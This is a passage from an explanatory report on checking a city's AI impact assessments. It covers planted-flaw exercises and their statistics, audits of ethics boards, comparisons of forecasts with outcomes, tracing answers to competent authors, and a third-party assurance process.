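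The reviewer also needs a scoring rule beforehand. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* describes a 1982 study by Goldman and Katz, in which 22 US ethics boards reviewed three deliberately flawed research plans. The boards were fairly consistent in objecting to the consent forms but not in identifying what was wrong with them. An assessment team that writes "the data section needs work" shouldn't get credit for finding the error in the data. One board's chair objected that judging scientific design wasn't the boards' job, so the reviewer and the team should also agree on what the team is responsible for finding.

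#### What 6 out of 10 can show

Suppose the team finds six of the ten flaws. The best estimate of its detection rate is 60%, but the exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. The result is therefore consistent with a team that misses almost three-quarters of such flaws or one that misses about one in eight.

Ten flaws are enough to show that a team that finds only six is not near-perfect, because a team that normally finds 95% of flaws would find six or fewer only about once in 1,000 exercises. But ten are too few to rank teams. If another team found eight, its interval would be 44% to 97%, and the difference could easily be luck. Even a team that found all ten might normally miss up to 31% of flaws.

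If the team finds 60 of 100 flaws, the interval narrows to between 50% and 70%. The city could reach 100 flaws by combining the results of ten exercises, but the real uncertainty would be larger because flaws in the same file aren't independent. For example, if the lawyer is ill that week, the team may miss every legal flaw.

Which flaws the team missed can be more informative than how many. Suppose three of the ten flaws were legal, and the team missed four flaws, including all three legal ones. If misses were random, this would happen about 3% of the time (7 of 210 possible combinations). This is a good reason to look at the team's legal expertise if the reviewer already suspected a problem there. A reviewer who searches all four kinds of judgment for a pattern is more likely to find one by chance.

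#### A false claim that nobody checked

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes a more elaborate test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress. Investigators made up a company, a researcher and a surgical device, and sent three ethics boards a plan to test the device on people. One board thought the plan "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously. An employee of another board called it "junk", and a member of the third said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

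The investigators had told the board that the US drug and device regulator had already cleared the device. The board approved the plan without checking this, although a search of a public database would have shown no clearance. US policy requires these boards to have members from different professions, but varied backgrounds don't help the board catch a false statement if no member checks it.

One approval out of three is weak evidence of how often boards make this mistake. The 95% interval is roughly 1% to 91%, and the investigators deliberately chose boards that required less initial paperwork. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a city can often run a system to see whether the supplier's description is correct. Flaws planted in a document test only how carefully the team reads, so the reviewer could also plant errors in the test data, such as wrong outcomes for one group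 of applicants, to test how well the team measures.

Inventing ten believable flaws might take two days, and the team then spends another 80 hours on an assessment that nobody will use. The exercise also can't measure how well the team finds harms that the person planting the flaws didn't think of.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

To compare forecasts with outcomes, the team has to record its forecasts before the launch. For each important harm, the team writes down how many people it expects the harm to affect, by when, and how the city will find out. It should also forecast the harm with and without the planned safeguards, so that the warning doesn't look wrong if a safeguard works.

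Suppose the deputy city manager approves a one-year trial of the fraud system with the six-week delay unchanged. The caseworkers had estimated that 450 of the 880 wrongly flagged households, or 51%, would miss a rent payment. At the end of the year, the city phones a random sample of 100 of the wrongly flagged households, and 70 say they missed a payment. The 95% interval is 60% to 79%, so the forecast looks too low.

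The city then phones 100 similar households that were never flagged and finds that 20 of them also missed a payment. The delay therefore seems to account for about 50 percentage points of the missed-payment rate, almost exactly what the caseworkers forecast. Whether they were right depends on whether they meant all missed payments or only those caused by the delay, and nobody wrote down which.

Environmental forecasts have the same problem. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) reports a comparison of 865 predictions for 28 British building and planning projects with what actually happened. The researchers used site visits, interviews and documents:

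| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% |

The researchers found that 79% of the predictions they could check were accurate or nearly so. They could not check the others, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the timing was wrong. They found only six impacts that nobody had predicted.

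EIANZ's *dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a page by the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, gives a similar account of the few studies on this question. Assessors rarely miss an impact, but they often overestimate or underestimate its size. Their reports also tend to leave out how uncertain the predictions are, partly because assessors want to look confident and avoid challenge.

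Environmental assessments usually draw on several kinds of specialist, which may be one reason they miss so few impacts. This is only weak support for mixed teams, because the British audit didn't compare projects by who had assessed them. The audit also suggests that teams with many specialists can still write forecasts that nobody can check.

The low number of surprises probably won't carry over to AI. People have built roads and housing for a long time, and neighbors notice noise or flooding. An AI supplier can change the system halfway through the year, and an applicant who gives up on a claim after a wrong flag may never tell anyone, so auditors may not know to count the error.

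The city should check forecast benefits as well. In *Years late and millions short* (2023), Collard, Dempsey and colleagues examined the economic forecasts for coal mines in British Columbia. They point out that promised benefits often persuade officials to accept environmental harm, but that hardly anyone checks whether the benefits arrive. For the fraud system, the city should check the forecast of 120 frauds a year.

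The 200 phone calls would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each. The larger drawback is that the results come a year late and cover only systems that the city approved, so a team that advised refusing a good system would never learn of its mistake.

### Tracing each answer to someone competent

The quickest test takes an afternoon. For each answer, the reviewer writes down who gave it, what evidence that person saw, what experience qualifies them, and whether they approved the final wording. The reviewer then calls that person and asks what would change the answer. Someone who only signed the page will probably struggle with this question, which people who did the work can usually answer.

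Suppose the record for question 8, on discrimination, contains only the word "legal". The reviewer learns that R. Haddad, the equality lawyer, was on leave and that J. Keller, the benefits and privacy lawyer, answered for her. Keller has never handled a discrimination case. The answer may still be correct, but Haddad or her deputy should read it before the deputy city manager relies on it.

A reviewer can confirm that a board has the required members without learning who answered which question. In the case of the 13 incomplete consent forms, tracing who answered each question could have shown whether any board member was responsible for comparing the forms with the regulations.

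At half an hour per answer, the nine questions take four and a half hours. The weakness of this check is that competent people make mistakes, and a reviewer from another field may judge competence by job title. Asking a second specialist "Would you send her this question?" is a better test of someone's competence than her job title.

### An outside process for AI systems

A city's own reviewer might hesitate to criticize colleagues, so *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a review process for people outside the team that builds and runs a system. The paper uses the accounting term "assurance" because the process examines how people built the system as well as what it does.

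The outside assessor first finds the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. A chart of responsibilities shows which stages of the work to ask each of them about, from the choice of problem to monitoring after launch. The assessor interviews them and collects data, code, models and documents, then uses a scoring guide to rate each topic from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades and recommends improvements. The lowest grade means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge, so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for a good result.

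Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems, each in an organization with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people about a private company's tool for tagging business documents and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Each interview lasted one to two hours. They also asked six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance for their opinions of the process.

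The interviews uncovered problems that could easily stay hidden on a form. Leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that the company was doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Its designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a person who used the tool there wanted concrete information on its effects but had no way to get it.

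Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people knew. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one user found it hard to answer questions about work from long ago. A city should therefore trace its answers within weeks of the assessment, while the people who wrote them are still there and remember their reasons.

The experts generally found the process thorough and easy to learn. They disagreed about how often assessors would make mistakes with it, and one warned that errors could be "quite severe" for a risky system. Another couldn't imagine any organization they had worked with volunteering for an outside assessment.

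These are promising results for a prototype, but Kim and colleagues tested only part of it. They didn't collect the data, model results or documents that the process requires, so the trials provide little evidence of how well it judges outcomes. They didn't interview anyone from the affected communities, and one housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. Nobody knew how many problems each system had, so the trials show that the process can find problems but not what share it finds. Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory and call for longer studies comparing teams that use the process with teams that don't.

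### Testing one assessor against a mixed team

None of these studies compared one assessor with a mixed team on the same AI system, which would be the most useful comparison for a city deciding how to staff its assessments. A study could do this by planting flaws in a set of files, then giving the same files to assessors working alone and to mixed teams who don't see the assessors' answers.

If individuals found 50% of the flaws and teams found 70%, the study would need roughly 90 flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means at least nine files with ten flaws each, and probably more because flaws in one file tend to be missed together. A team that spends 80 hours should find more flaws than a person who spends six, so some individuals should also get 80 hours. People in a third group could each work alone with a current AI model.

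One city can't easily run such a study, but it can manage the four tests. Each year, tracing all 15 full-team assessments would take about 68 hours, repeating two of them would take 160, one exercise with planted flaws would take 96, and one round of phone calls would take 50. Together that is about 374 hours, or 21% more than the 1,770 hours the city already spends on assessments. If that is too much, the city should keep the tracing and insist on forecasts that somebody can check later, since both take little time.

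### Signs a reviewer can look for

A reviewer with only an hour can start with the document. Each of these signs is a reason to make the check, not a finding against the team, because it may have an innocent explanation.

| Sign in the document | Likely organizational cause | Check to make |
|---|---|---|
| No answer has a named author | One person wrote everything, or the project leader didn't keep records | Ask who answered two of the hardest questions, and call them |
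| A technical question gets a procedural answer, such as "the data team monitors quality" | The question never reached anyone who had seen the results | Ask for the latest result and its date |
| Accuracy is a single percentage | Someone copied the supplier's figure | Ask for wrong flags and missed fraud, by group |
| Privacy gets four pages and discrimination gets two lines | The only lawyer on the team was a privacy lawyer | Have an equality lawyer read the two lines |
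| A six-week delay appears as "additional processing time" | Nobody who deals with applicants contributed | Show the passage to a caseworker and to someone whose payment was late |
| Two parts give different figures for the same thing | The specialists worked separately | Trace both figures to their source |
| Harms have no number or date | Nobody is responsible for checking the forecasts | Ask what result next year would prove the forecast wrong |
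| The contract is older than all the evidence | The department had decided before the assessment began | Ask what the team could still have changed |
| Nobody disagreed and no answer changed | The joint session was a formality, or the note-taker left out the arguments | Compare the specialists' private first judgments with the final text |
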